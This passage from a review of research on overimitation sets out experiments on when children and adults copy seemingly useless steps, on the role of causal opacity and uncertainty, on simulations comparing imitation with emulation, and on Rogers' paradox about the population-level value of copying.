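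Copying of useless steps varies with age and culture, which fits a flexible habit better than a fixed reflex. With unfamiliar puzzle boxes, children just under two copy almost no useless steps, and adults copy nearly all of them. But on a familiar task, such as making a sandwich, copying fell between the ages of three and five, as expected if children copy less when they understand more. Hoehl and colleagues warn that the tasks are too different to compare directly. Children from Bushman communities in southern Africa copy useless steps much as city children do, according to *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* (2010). Yet Berl and Hewlett (2015) found in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* that among Aka hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin, adults copied useless steps but children hardly did.

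A child who copies as a precaution should stop copying a step when there is good evidence that it is useless. In one experiment in the Hoehl review, five-year-olds who had learned a long method from a friendly adult dropped the useless steps when a second friendly adult showed them a short one. When the second adult ignored the children, they kept the steps, although the short method opened the box just as well. They may have trusted the second adult more when she was friendly, or thought she was giving them permission to skip the steps. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) took a more promising approach in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* and showed that statistical evidence about which actions work affects what children copy.

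Researchers could also ask children, before their own turn, to bet a sticker on whether the toy will come out for someone who skips the step. A child who wrongly believes the step is necessary should bet that it won't. A cautious child should be unsure, and a child who copies for social reasons should bet that it will but still perform the step. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that children copied less when the useless step made the experimenter lose something valuable, so copying is not wholly automatic, but the children may have been thinking of her loss. A better test would take a sticker from the child for each useless step, with no one watching. It would also give each child many turns, because few experiments have allowed more than two or three, which is hardly enough for a cautious child to start skipping steps.

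These tests would show what children believe, but not whether copying seemingly useless steps benefits them. To find that out, researchers would have to watch adults at home and at work and record how often a step that looks pointless to a child turns out to matter. Copying can be worthwhile even if few of these steps matter, as long as each takes seconds and skipping one that matters wastes minutes.

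## Do learners copy more when they are unsure how something works?

If children copy a puzzling step partly as a precaution, they should copy more when they are less sure how an object works. Researchers have tested this, but they mean different things by "unsure". Some change how much of the mechanism a learner can see or how much experience the learner has had with the task, while others look at how confident the learner feels.

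Causal opacity and uncertainty do not always go together. Someone who has used the same coffee machine for ten years may know which steps matter without ever having seen inside it. Watching a single repair video may also leave someone confident but wrong. The chimpanzees that began with the clear box mostly ignored the useless hole when the box was opaque, perhaps because they had already learned what was inside.

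### Hiding the mechanism

In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018) gave Horner and Whiten's boxes to 165 children aged four to seven at Edinburgh Zoo. Each child watched two adults demonstrate on either the clear box or the opaque one. One adult opened the door at the front and put in the stick. The other did the same, but also slid back the bolts on top and tapped the stick three times on the barrier inside. Neither adult took out a prize, so the child could not tell which method worked.

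For about half the children, the experimenter first gave a lesson to the adult who would use the long method. A screen hid the box, but the child could see that a lesson was going on and hear the tapping.

Burdett and colleagues scored each child's useless actions from 0 to 6, with a point for each of the two bolts and for each tap up to four. The average scores of the six- and seven-year-olds were:

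| | Clear box | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Lesson | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Opaque walls raised the older children's scores by about two points, with or without the lesson, and both differences were statistically significant. The lesson raised scores by less than one point, whether or not the walls were opaque, and neither difference was significant. According to the paper's abstract, both the walls and the lesson had an effect, but the evidence that the lesson mattered on its own is weak. However, each group had only about 20 children, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

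Among the four- and five-year-olds, neither the walls nor the lesson made a significant difference. In Horner and Whiten's study, three- and four-year-olds also copied about as much with one box as with the other. Burdett and colleagues suggest that younger children may not yet see the value of a lesson that someone else receives. That could explain why the lesson didn't affect them, but not why the walls didn't.

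The older children had two adults to choose between, so the results do not simply show that they were keener to copy when the box was opaque. Without a lesson, 80% used the short method on the clear box, but they split evenly on the opaque one. Hiding the mechanism took away a reason to reject the long method, but it did not lead most of them to prefer it. A very cautious child would have preferred it, since it included everything in the short one. The share using the long method reached a clear majority, 74%, only when the box was opaque and the adult had also had a lesson.

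Children can also be unsure whether a demonstration is any good. In *“Model age-based” and “copy when uncertain” biases in children’s social learning*, Wood, Harrison and colleagues (2016) showed 120 children aged four to six videos of an adult and a child using different tools to get a toy gibbon out of a mostly transparent box. Some videos ended before the toy came out, and half included useless actions such as tapping. About two-thirds of the children used the child's tool first. The researchers expected doubt to strengthen children's preference for one demonstrator, but neither shortening the videos nor adding useless actions changed that preference.

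The useless actions did affect whether children later tried both tools. Over five turns, 76% of the children who had seen no useless actions tried both, compared with 51% of those who had seen some. Wood, Harrison and colleagues think the useless actions may have made children less sure of the demonstrators, so they stayed with the tool that had already worked. But a video that stopped early should also have made children unsure, and it had no such effect.

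### A hard first try

In the first experiment of Williamson, Meltzoff and Markman's *Prior Experiences and Perceived Efficacy Influence 3-Year-Olds’ Imitation* (2008), 24 children saw the same demonstrations, but some had struggled with the task beforehand. In one task, the children first opened a drawer to get a toy, and hidden putty made the drawer stick for half of them. An adult then pressed a button on a second drawer and opened it smoothly. The children could not see that the button did nothing. In another task, a hidden fishing reel made a toy car hard to move for half of the children before the adult pushed a second car with two fingers.

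Children who had struggled copied the adult's technique on 54% of trials, compared with 17% for those who had found the task easy. Before the demonstration, both groups had used these techniques on about 10% of trials, so the children who had found the task easy hardly copied.

In a second experiment, all 36 children had difficulty on their first try. They copied the adult on 54% of trials when the adult's technique seemed to work, but on only 17% and 13% in two groups where the adult's container stayed shut. The children were looking for a technique that worked better than their own, so struggling did not make them copy everything.

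A third experiment, with another 36 children, shows that a child can leave out a step and still remember it. These children had an easy first try and watched the adult, but then found the last container locked. On 88% of trials they tried their own way first. They then used the adult's technique on 83% of trials if it had worked for her, 50% if it had failed, and 8% if they had seen no demonstration. Remembering the step makes it less risky to skip, as long as the learner can tell when something has gone wrong.

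In *Own and others' prior experiences influence children's imitation of causal acts*, Williamson and Meltzoff (2011) found that children also copied more after watching another person struggle, so the child's own frustration cannot fully explain the increase in copying.

It is less clear that these children were unsure. A child whose drawer sticks has learned that her own way works badly, and she may be certain of it. In Williamson and colleagues' first experiment, 7 of the 12 children who had struggled made comments such as "It's stuck", compared with 1 of the other 12. These comments confirm that the children found the task hard, but not that they were unsure how the drawer worked.

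### Children with a solution of their own

*Copy me or copy you?* (Wood, Kendal and Flynn, 2013) reports a study of how children who already have a successful method respond to a demonstration. The researchers gave 167 five-year-olds a transparent box that released a sticker when a child either pulled a drawer or pushed a sweeper. Of the 104 children who first tried it alone, 74 succeeded. The other 63 first watched a puppet use one of the two methods. After the sticker dropped, the puppet moved the drawer or sweeper five more times for no reason. Later, some children saw the puppet use the method they already knew, some saw it use the other method, and some saw no further demonstration.

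Children who had found their own solution went on to make a median of zero useless movements, compared with one for children who had learned from the puppet. This is weak evidence that experience reduces copying, because the comparison is unfair in two ways. The first group included only children who could work out the box alone, so they may have understood it better to begin with. Also, 21 of the 74 children in that group never saw the puppet open the box, so they had no useless movements to copy.

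A fairer comparison includes only children who saw the puppet use a second method and then tried it. Half of the 24 who had found their first method alone made at least one useless movement, compared with at least about three-quarters of the 16 who had learned theirs from the puppet. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small, and the problem of ability remains.

Of the 32 children who had found one method and then saw the puppet use the other, 24 switched to the puppet's method on their next turn, although their own worked just as well. Many of them left out the useless part of the new method, which suggests that experience made them more selective without making them less interested in what others do.

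### How confident adults feel

Adults can report how confident they are. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2012) describes a series of experiments that tested nine hypotheses from evolutionary models. Wood, Kendal and Flynn cite this work and Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s as evidence that people are more likely to keep their own answer if they are confident in it. They add that the same is true of people with a higher success rate. This makes the link with confidence hard to interpret, because confident people often have good reason to be confident, and people who are usually right should copy less however confident they feel.

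Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by controlling how certain people are. *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* describes an online experiment that did this. People made more use of a peer's information when they were uncertain themselves, especially if the peer was confident. The effect of their own certainty was small, with a coefficient of 0.05 on a measure that averaged 0.34.

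The review *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* describes a similar experiment with fringe-lipped bats. Researchers trained some bats on a sound that always signalled food and others on a sound that signalled it only half the time. Bats trained on the unreliable sound were more likely to switch to a sound that another bat was using successfully.

These experiments are better evidence that uncertainty causes learners to rely on others. But the bats learned which sound to follow and the people took account of a peer's information, so none of them had to decide whether to copy a puzzling step. Uncertainty also has limits as an explanation for when people rely on others, because people in laboratory experiments consistently make too little use of what others know, according to *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*.

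### When the goal is unclear

A learner may understand how everything works and still be unsure what the demonstrator wants. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2020) studied this kind of doubt in *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*. They proposed that people weigh repeating the other person's choice against goal inference, which the researchers call goal emulation.

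Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) turned the task into a fishing game. There are three boats and three kinds of fish. Only one kind is worth points at any time, and it changes every six or seven turns. Participants know what each boat tends to catch, but only a mentor knows which kind of fish is valuable. On about two-thirds of the turns, participants watch the mentor choose between two of the boats. On the other turns, they choose for themselves.

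Suppose the boats' catches are as follows:

| Boat | Trout | Perch | Carp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Blue | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Green | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The mentor first chooses green over blue. This rules out perch, since blue would have been better for perch, but she could be after trout or carp. Next she chooses red over blue, which makes sense only if she wants trout. On the third turn, she chooses green over blue again.

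The mentor chose green only because red was not available. The participant must now choose between green and red. A participant who copies the mentor's last choice takes green, while one who has inferred the goal takes red, the better boat for trout. If the valuable fish has a 20% chance of changing on each turn, red has about a 60% chance of catching it and green about 29%.

Charpentier and colleagues' proposal is that people combine the strategies:

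P(choice) = ω × P(choice if inferring the goal) + (1 − ω) × P(choice if copying)

The weight on goal inference, ω, depends on how reliable that inference currently is. After the mentor's first choice, trout and carp are equally likely, so ω should be low and the participant should lean towards copying. After the second choice, ω should rise. Suppose goal inference would lead the participant to choose red 90% of the time, and copying 20% of the time. The participant would then choose red 76% of the time if ω is 0.8, and 41% of the time if ω is 0.3.

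Charpentier and colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of people, the second as a preregistered replication. People used both copying and goal inference and shifted between them. In the best-fitting model, copying meant repeating only the partner's last choice, and the weight given to each strategy depended only on how reliable goal inference was. Activity in several brain regions varied with that reliability in both groups. The researchers had not preregistered this version of the weighting rule, so it is less secure than the finding that people use both strategies. The brain data also do not prove that this activity causes people to switch strategies.

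Even if the rule is right, it does not show that people copy more when causes are hidden. Participants in the fishing game know what each boat catches, so there is no causal opacity. They copy when they cannot tell what the mentor wants. The cook's apprentice has the opposite problem. He knows the cook wants a good meal, but he does not know what the hard boil does.

Goal inference and copying can also work together. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), adults playing an online game watched two characters collect coloured gems and could work out which character shared their own preferences. The experimenters then hid most of the map, so players knew what the gems were worth but not where they were. Of 72 players, 63 followed the character that shared their preferences. They seem to have inferred the characters' goals to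 decide whom to follow, and then copied the route because they could not plan one. But the experimenters did not run this test with the map visible, so the study does not show how much of the copying was due to hiding the map.

### Why a bigger reward should have mattered

Working out someone's goal seems to take more thought than repeating their choice. If people save effort when little is at stake, they should infer goals more often when the reward is larger. Earlier research found that people learning alone put more effort into planning when the stakes were higher and planning improved their results.

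Levy and colleagues tested the idea by making valuable fish worth ten times as much in half of the blocks, which they called festival days. They also had the valuable fish change at the rate that would give goal inference the largest advantage. They analyzed data from 226 adults.

A mixture of goal inference and copying the last choice fitted people's behaviour best. On a measure that penalises complicated models, where lower is better, the mixture scored 14,670, goal inference alone 15,102 and copying alone 16,671. Letting the weight on each strategy vary with the size of the reward worsened the score to 14,795. The estimated weight on goal inference was 0.64 for small rewards and 0.63 for large ones. In the choices designed to separate the strategies, people followed goal inference 62% of the time, and the size of the reward made no significant difference. The data make a change of much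 more than six percentage points unlikely.

This is hard to explain with a cost-benefit account, which has the same form as the keep-or-drop rule. Under that account, a learner should infer the goal when the extra chance of success, multiplied by the reward, outweighs the effort. A reward ten times as large should make the effort worthwhile on many more turns. However, the sums were small. The maximum bonus of $3.50 works out at about one cent for a valuable fish on an ordinary day and 13 cents on a festival day.

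Levy and colleagues favor the explanation that inferring the goal was too easy. Participants could see what each boat caught, and people often work out what others want without trying. If inferring the goal took almost no effort, it would be worthwhile even for the small reward. But then participants should have inferred the goal nearly all the time, and they did not. Levy and colleagues suggest that participants may have copied when their attention lapsed or when they could not make sense of the mentor's choices.

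The result is easier to reconcile with the reliability rule, because a bigger prize does not make anyone surer which fish the mentor is after. But Levy and colleagues did not test whether the weight changed with reliability from turn to turn. People could produce a fixed mixture by switching sensibly between strategies, or by usually inferring the goal and sometimes losing attention.

### Is doubt the reason?

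There is good evidence that hiding a mechanism makes six- and seven-year-olds copy more, because Burdett and colleagues assigned the boxes at random. It is less certain that doubt about the mechanism is the reason. An opaque box may also seem more like a trick or a game, so a child might think the tapping is one of the rules. Williamson and colleagues also assigned children at random, but they varied how well the child's own method worked. Studies in which people rate their own confidence, or in which children are grouped by whether they solved a puzzle, show only a correlation.

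In theory, only some kinds of doubt should increase copying. In the evolutionary model in *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, copying did better when it was hard to tell which behaviour worked best, but worse when the environment changed too often for the previous generation's knowledge to be useful. So a learner who doubts that a method still works has a reason not to copy it.

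A more direct test would change how sure people feel without changing what they know about the object. Experimenters could give adults a quiz about machines, tell a random half that they had done well and the rest that they had done badly, and then show everyone the same demonstration on an opaque box. If low confidence makes people copy puzzling steps, those told they had done badly should copy more. The experimenters would also need to repeat this with a clear box. If people told they had done badly copied more there too, they might just be more anxious to please.

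## On which tasks does copying actions beat copying results?

People may copy more when they are unsure how something works, but whether copying helps them depends on the task. *Modeling imitation and emulation in constrained search spaces* (Acerbi, Tennie and Nunn, 2010) uses a computer simulation to compare learners who can see a demonstrator's actions with learners who can see only the result.

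The simulated task consists of two actions, each of which a learner can perform in 15 ways. The 225 possible combinations form a grid, and one of them is the best. Each learner starts on a random square. At every step she considers moving to a random neighbouring square, which would change one of her actions slightly, and accepts or refuses the move based on what she can see.

| Learner | What she can see | Moves she refuses |
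|---|---|---|
| Individual learner | Her own benefit | Any that would reduce her benefit |
| Imitator | The demonstrator's two actions, and her own benefit | Any that would change an action that already matches the demonstrator's |
| Emulator | Whether her result looks like the demonstrator's, and her own benefit | Any that would lose a result she already has |

When the demonstration gives an imitator or an emulator no reason to refuse a move, she judges it by how it benefits her, as an individual learner would. A real imitator can often copy an action after seeing it. The simulated imitators have to find the matching action through practice, like someone learning a tennis serve, although they recognise it when they perform it.

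### Smooth, peaked and hidden-plateau tasks

Acerbi, Tennie and Nunn compared three landscapes, which map how much benefit each combination brings. On the smooth task, the benefit rises steadily towards the best combination. Catching prey may be like this, because a slightly clumsy technique still catches the animal but takes more effort. On the peaked task, only the best combination produces any result or benefit. Some knots are like this, because tying them almost correctly leaves only a tangle. On the hidden plateau task, only the best combination brings a benefit, but those close to it produce something that looks right, such as a knot that has the correct shape but does not hold.

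The researchers ran 10,000 imitators, 10,000 emulators and 10,000 individual learners on each task. On the smooth task, all three did about equally well, and the demonstrator was little help. Imitators relied on their own benefit in 77% of steps and emulators in 98%. On the peaked task, imitators found the best combination much sooner than the others. Emulators and individual learners searched more or less at random because they got no feedback when they were close. On the hidden plateau task, imitators and emulators both beat individual learners.

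### Why a single peak is hard to find

An emulator on the peaked task is like a thief facing a lock with two dials of 15 positions each. The lock opens only when both dials are right, so he may have to try all 225 combinations, and will need 113 tries on average even if he never repeats one. The imitator's lock also clicks whenever one of the dials is right, so she can set them one at a time, in at most 30 tries and about 16 on average. The simulated learners take longer than this because they can move only one square at a time and often return to squares they have already tried. But the imitators are still ahead because they can check each action separately.

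With *n* actions and *v* variants of each, a blind search faces *v*ⁿ combinations, while separate checks take at most *n* × *v* tries. The gap grows very quickly as a procedure gets longer. With 15 variants of each action, the figures are:

| Number of actions | Most tries in a blind search | Most tries with separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 30 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 45 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 75 |
| 10 | about 577 billion | 150 |

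On a smooth task, the rising benefit shows a learner that she is making progress, as the clicks do. Improving one action gives her a slightly better outcome even if the other action is still wrong, so she doesn't need a demonstrator to tell her so.

These figures also hold only if every action matters, which is often untrue of the procedures people copy. If only *m* of a procedure's ten actions affect the outcome, a random attempt has a 1 in *v*ᵐ chance of success. With 15 variants of each action, blind search takes 15 attempts on average if one action matters, 225 if two do, and 3,375 if three do. An imitator who matches all ten actions needs about 80 attempts in each case, which is slower than blind search if one action matters but much faster if two or three do. Someone who cannot tell which actions are essential therefore has good reason to copy them all, provided that near misses give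 no feedback.

Similar arithmetic explains how emulators can keep up on a hidden plateau. An emulator first has to find the plateau, and then the best combination within it. If she never repeats a try and can stay on the plateau once she has found it, the averages are:

| Size of plateau | Tries to find the plateau | Further tries to find the best combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 113 | 0 | 113 |
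| 3 × 3 | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| 5 × 5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 9 × 9 | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| 15 × 15 | 1 | 112 | 113 |

A tiny plateau is hard to find, and a huge one gives little information about where the best combination is. In the simulations, emulators could match imitators when the plateau was medium-sized, like the 5 × 5 one in the main simulation, but did worse when it was much smaller or larger.

### Passing the skill on

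Acerbi and colleagues also simulated transmission chains of 100 learners. The first learner watches a demonstrator who performs the best combination. After a fixed number of steps, the learner becomes the demonstrator for the next learner, whether or not she has mastered the task. A learner who has fully copied a poorer combination spends any remaining steps on individual learning.

On the peaked task, chains of imitators preserved the best combination if each learner had about 500 steps or more. Chains of emulators never fully preserved it, even with 1,000 steps each. On the hidden plateau task, the two kinds of chain did equally well once learners had more than about 500 steps.

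A skill passed along a chain of learners must be copied very reliably, because even a low failure rate compounds. If each learner has a 99% chance of picking up the skill from someone who has it, the chance that it passes through all 100 learners in a chain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A later learner could rediscover a lost skill, but on a peaked task she would have to search for it blindly.

### What the model takes for granted

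The assumption that most favours imitation in the main simulation is that the demonstrator always performs the best combination. If she were one square away from it on the peaked task, an imitator who copied her exactly would gain nothing. In the chains, later demonstrators can be wrong, but the first is still perfect.

The model also assumes that all three ways of learning take the same effort per try. In practice, following someone's hands usually takes more time and attention than looking at a finished knot. On the peaked task, the imitator averages 16 tries and the emulator 113, as given above, so imitation stays ahead unless each of its tries takes about seven times as much effort. On the 5 × 5 plateau, the averages are 16 and 21, so imitation loses its lead if each of its tries takes about a third more effort.

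A third assumption is that only one combination is best. If ten of the 225 worked equally well, a blind search would take about 21 tries on average instead of 113. Many real problems have several good solutions, which makes the case for copying any one of them exactly much weaker.

The model overstates how well emulators do in one respect, because failed attempts carry no penalty. A simulated emulator can try one combination after another until the benefit appears. Kidney beans present something like a hidden plateau, since slow-cooked beans look as good as boiled ones, but a cook who experimented this way would have to eat each batch to find out whether it was safe.

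### Arrowheads with narrow peaks

Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, tested part of this theory by having 80 students design a virtual arrowhead. The students set its height, width and thickness from 1 to 100 and chose its shape and colour. After each simulated hunt, they scored up to about 1,000 calories. Height, width and thickness each had two good values, one better than the other, so a student could arrive at a design that beat all similar designs but was still far from the best.

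For half the students, the peaks were wide, and the score rose gradually as they approached a good value. For the other half, the peaks were narrow, and many changes made no difference to the score. Everyone played three seasons of 30 hunts, and the peaks moved between seasons. Twenty students worked alone. The other 60 could also copy any of five demonstrators, whose total scores they could see. The researchers had created the demonstrators artificially so that one would reach the best design by the end of each season.

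On the last hunt of a season, students working alone scored 119 calories less with narrow peaks than with wide ones. Students who could copy beat those working alone by 231 calories when the peaks were narrow and by 162 when they were wide. So being able to copy helped more on the task where trial and error gave less feedback, as the theory predicts, although only ten students worked alone on each version.

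Yet students did not copy significantly more often when copying was worth more. They copied on 31% of hunts with narrow peaks and 25% with wide ones, but individuals varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The incentive to copy was weak. Acerbi and colleagues estimate that a student who always copied would have earned only about 50 pence more over the whole experiment than one who never did. They also suggest that Western students may be too inclined to work things out for themselves, since an earlier study with the same task found more copying among people in mainland China.

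The experiment does not compare copying actions with copying results. A student who copied an arrowhead got every detail of the design and did not have to work out how to make it.

### A net that hides how it was made

Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012), in *Social learners require process information to outperform individual learners*, compared copying actions with copying results on a task in which the finished product does not reveal the method. They asked 120 adults, in groups of five, to build virtual fishing nets from ropes and knots. Each player had 15 trials and earned money according to their rank in the group.

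Some of the rules concerned the order of the work. Where two ropes crossed at an attaching point, the player had to knot them together before adding another rope. If the net used ropes of different thicknesses, the player had to attach the thickest first and the thinnest last. Breaking either rule lowered the expected catch, but a finished net looked the same whichever order the player had followed.

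A third of the players could see only the other group members' scores. Another third could also see pictures of their finished nets, and the rest could watch the nets being built step by step. Players who could watch the steps had significantly higher total scores than players in either of the other conditions. Players who saw only the finished nets did not do significantly better than those who saw only scores.

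This is the clearest experimental support for the advantage of copying actions on an opaque task. But Derex and colleagues wrote the ordering rules so that a picture of the net would not be enough. The experiment shows that people can use a demonstrator's steps well when they need them, but it does not show how often real tools require them. It also had only eight groups in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the finished nets. When the researchers compared each player's best net instead of the total score, the advantage of seeing the steps over seeing the product was no longer significant.

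Groups that had no contact with one another came to build similar nets when their players could copy, but the shape they settled on was not the most productive.

Derex and colleagues also give a historical example. After an epidemic in 1820 killed many older members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, the survivors went without kayaks or bows and arrows for more than 40 years. They remembered what these things were but not how to make them. The case is less clear than the experiment because people buried such objects with their owners, which also left the survivors fewer and fewer examples to study.

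### Aeroplanes, towers and baskets

On several other tasks, seeing the actions made no measurable difference. In Caldwell and Millen's *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009), 700 people in chains of ten built paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible. The researchers controlled whether people could watch others folding, inspect finished planes or receive instruction. Any one of these was enough for the planes to improve along the chain.

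Derex and colleagues object that a paper aeroplane is not opaque. Its creases show where to fold, and most participants will have made one as children. This is a fair objection to using the result as evidence about all technology, but it also supports the 2010 model's main prediction that the value of seeing actions depends on the task.

Towers are similarly transparent. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (Reindl, Apperly and colleagues, 2017), children aged four to six were asked to build something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. Children who saw no example built towers averaging 17.8 cm. The average was 28.1 cm for children who had watched an adult build a tripod-based tower, and 28.6 cm for those who had seen only the finished tower. After allowing for age and sex, watching the adult is unlikely to have added more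 than about 6 cm compared with seeing only the finished tower. However, only a few children in either group copied the tripod, so most seem to have learned something simpler, perhaps just that a tall tower was possible.

Adults can copy a finished tower much more closely. In *End State Copying by Humans (Homo sapiens)*, Caldwell, Schillinger and colleagues (2012) showed 80 adults towers made of spaghetti and modelling clay, or photographs of them, and asked them to build as high as they could. Half saw a tripod design and half saw a box-like one. People reproduced most features of the design they had seen, although nobody had told them to copy. The median height was about 51 cm for those who saw box-like towers and between 71 and 78 cm for those who saw tripods. So people can copy results faithfully too, and can pick up a poor design by doing so. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that copying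 a tower that clearly stood up may have seemed safer than trying something new.

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, used a less familiar task, in which 190 participants made baskets from everyday materials to carry as much rice as possible. Most worked in chains of six, in which they could inspect earlier baskets, watch others building or receive spoken advice. The loads increased at similar rates in all the chains, but some groups' baskets broke more often. Excluding the first person in each chain, 14 of 50 baskets broke among people who inspected finished ones, 10 of 50 among those who watched, and 1 of 50 among those who received advice.

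The comparison between watching and inspecting was not quite fair, because people who inspected a basket also learned how much it had carried, and people who watched did not. Zwirner and Thornton point out the opposite problem in an earlier experiment, in which people built weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay. The devices improved when people could watch others building, but not when they saw only finished devices. But people who saw only finished devices didn't know how well the devices had worked, so they couldn't tell which were worth copying.

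### A harder object to copy

Comparing nets with aeroplanes is difficult because the experiments differed in many ways. *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution* (Lucas, Kings and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using the same procedure for an easy and a hard object. Its 624 participants each tried to make a container that held as many marbles as possible. Some folded a floating container from a sheet of waterproof paper, while others made a carrier with handles from 30 pipe-cleaners. The fuzz on pipe-cleaners makes it hard to see how they join. In a pilot study, people could reproduce the paper containers by inspecting them, but needed the original maker's help to reproduce the pipe-cleaner ones accurately.

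Sixty chains of ten people took part, with ten chains for each combination of material and learning method. Participants inspected the two most recent containers, watched earlier members of the chain at work, or received spoken teaching. Everyone had seven minutes of access to this information and five minutes to build. Another 24 people worked alone and made ten containers each.

The paper containers improved over the generations, and the learning method made no clear difference. With pipe-cleaners, chains with teaching improved faster than chains in which people watched, by 0.23 per generation on the scale used in the analysis (plausible range 0.03 to 0.44). Their estimated advantage over chains in which people inspected finished containers was 0.16, but the range of −0.09 to 0.40 includes zero.

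With pipe-cleaners, people who watched an earlier container being built did no better than people who only inspected one, and if anything did slightly worse. The watchers should have done better if copying actions is best whenever the method is hard to see. But Lucas and colleagues note that the watchers were at a disadvantage, because the timetable made them miss part of the construction, while the inspectors could examine the whole container.

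The landscape may also be part of the explanation. Over the generations, paper containers from separate chains converged on a wide, flat tray, but pipe-cleaner containers remained as varied as they had been at the start. This suggests that many pipe-cleaner designs worked reasonably well. The model's argument for copying actions depends on a narrow peak, and a task can be opaque without having one. A learner who cannot see how a container is made may still do well if she can invent another that holds as many marbles.

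### When watching is not enough

Tying knots is closer to the peaked task. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson, 2017) describes an experiment in which some people saw only a finished knot, some also saw the stages of tying it, and others could interact with an experienced partner. The partner's help made a difference only with the most complex knots, where it was more useful than seeing the stages, so information about the method was not always enough by itself.

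*Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, a study of tool-making crows, interprets the human experiments as showing that finished products are enough for transparent tasks, such as making paper planes and baskets, but not for opaque ones, such as making stone tools. The stone-tool evidence doesn't show that copying actions works better, though. Zwirner and Thornton describe a flint-knapping experiment in which chains of novices started with an expert. Spoken teaching improved the novices' performance, but neither watching nor inspecting finished tools did. Even with teaching, the skill declined along the chain, though more slowly.

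The simulated imitators always know when an action matches the demonstrator's. A human novice watching a flint-knapper may see where the hammer lands but misjudge its angle or force, and so believe she is copying accurately when she isn't. A teacher can watch her strike the stone and correct her.

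## When does copying pay for a whole population?

A learner who copies a knot or a fishing net relies on what somebody else worked out. If everyone copied, nobody would work anything out, so copying may benefit one person but not a whole population. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a simple model to show that natural selection can make copying common without making the population any better off.

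Many researchers had assumed that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, culture must on average help people to survive and reproduce. Rogers tested this idea with a model of an imaginary species, the snerdwump, in which each individual either learns for itself or copies a random member of the previous generation. In the model, copying evolved without improving the snerdwumps' average survival and reproduction, a result biologists now call Rogers' paradox.

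### Deriving the paradox

Suppose that only one behaviour suits the environment at any time. It brings a benefit *b*, and an outdated behaviour brings nothing. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but lose *c* in finding it, so they gain *b* − *c* whatever the others do. Copiers avoid this loss and gain *qb* on average, where *q* is the chance that a copied behaviour still suits the environment.

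The value of *q* depends on how many others are copying. Let *x* be the share of copiers, and *u* the chance that the environment changes from one generation to the next and makes all earlier behaviour useless. With probability 1 − *x*, a copier learns from an individual learner, whose behaviour was right a generation ago. With probability *x*, she learns from another copier, whose behaviour was right with probability *q*. In both cases, the behaviour is useful only if the environment has not changed since:

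*q* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *x*) + *xq*]

Collecting the terms in *q* gives

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *x*) / (1 − (1 − *u*)*x*).

If *b* is 10, *c* is 3 and *u* is 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Share of copiers | Chance that a copy still works | Copiers earn | Individual learners earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 87% | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
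| 74% | 70% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 47% | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

Copiers spread as long as they earn more than individual learners. They stop spreading when *qb* = *b* − *c*. Here, that happens when *q* is 0.7 and copiers make up about 74% of the population. Everyone then earns 7, the same as before anyone copied.

The population's average payoff would be highest, at 7.6, with about 47% copiers. But copiers would then get about 8.3 and individual learners only 7, so copying would continue to spread. Each new copier avoids the burden of learning individually but makes the information slightly more outdated for the other copiers.

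Rogers listed features missing from his model that might make human culture beneficial, and he did not conclude that culture is useless. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, and learners do not prefer useful behaviour. Individuals also do not improve on what they copy or consider how good the available information is when deciding whether to copy. Later researchers have added these features to see which of them resolve the paradox.

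### How quickly the environment changes

The first copier in a population of individual learners earns (1 − *u*)*b*, so copying can spread only if *u* is less than *c*/*b*. In the example, the chance of a change must be below 30% per generation. Kandler and Laland (2013) report that the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached the same general conclusion, that copying evolves less easily when the environment is more likely to change. If the environment never changed, though, natural selection could build the right behaviour into the genes. Theorists therefore expect learners to rely on copying most when change is neither very fast nor very slow.

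In 1988, Boyd and Richerson also described how a population can keep a locally useful behaviour common if its members act on their own evidence when it is compelling and otherwise copy faithfully. This works if the environment changes slowly enough and few enough people move between habitats. Opaque practices are a difficult case for this rule because hardly anyone has compelling evidence about them, so nearly everyone copies and the practice stays common whether or not it still works.

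That does little harm if the practice cannot go out of date. Rogers calculates that when 90% of a population copies, its behaviour can stay closely matched to the environment (a correlation of 0.9) only if changes are about 162 generations apart, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. He suspects this is unrealistically slow, and it probably is for the movements of game or the timing of rain. But the heat needed to destroy the toxin in a kidney bean does not change. For practices like boiling beans, copying errors are a greater danger than outdated information.

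### Copy first, then check

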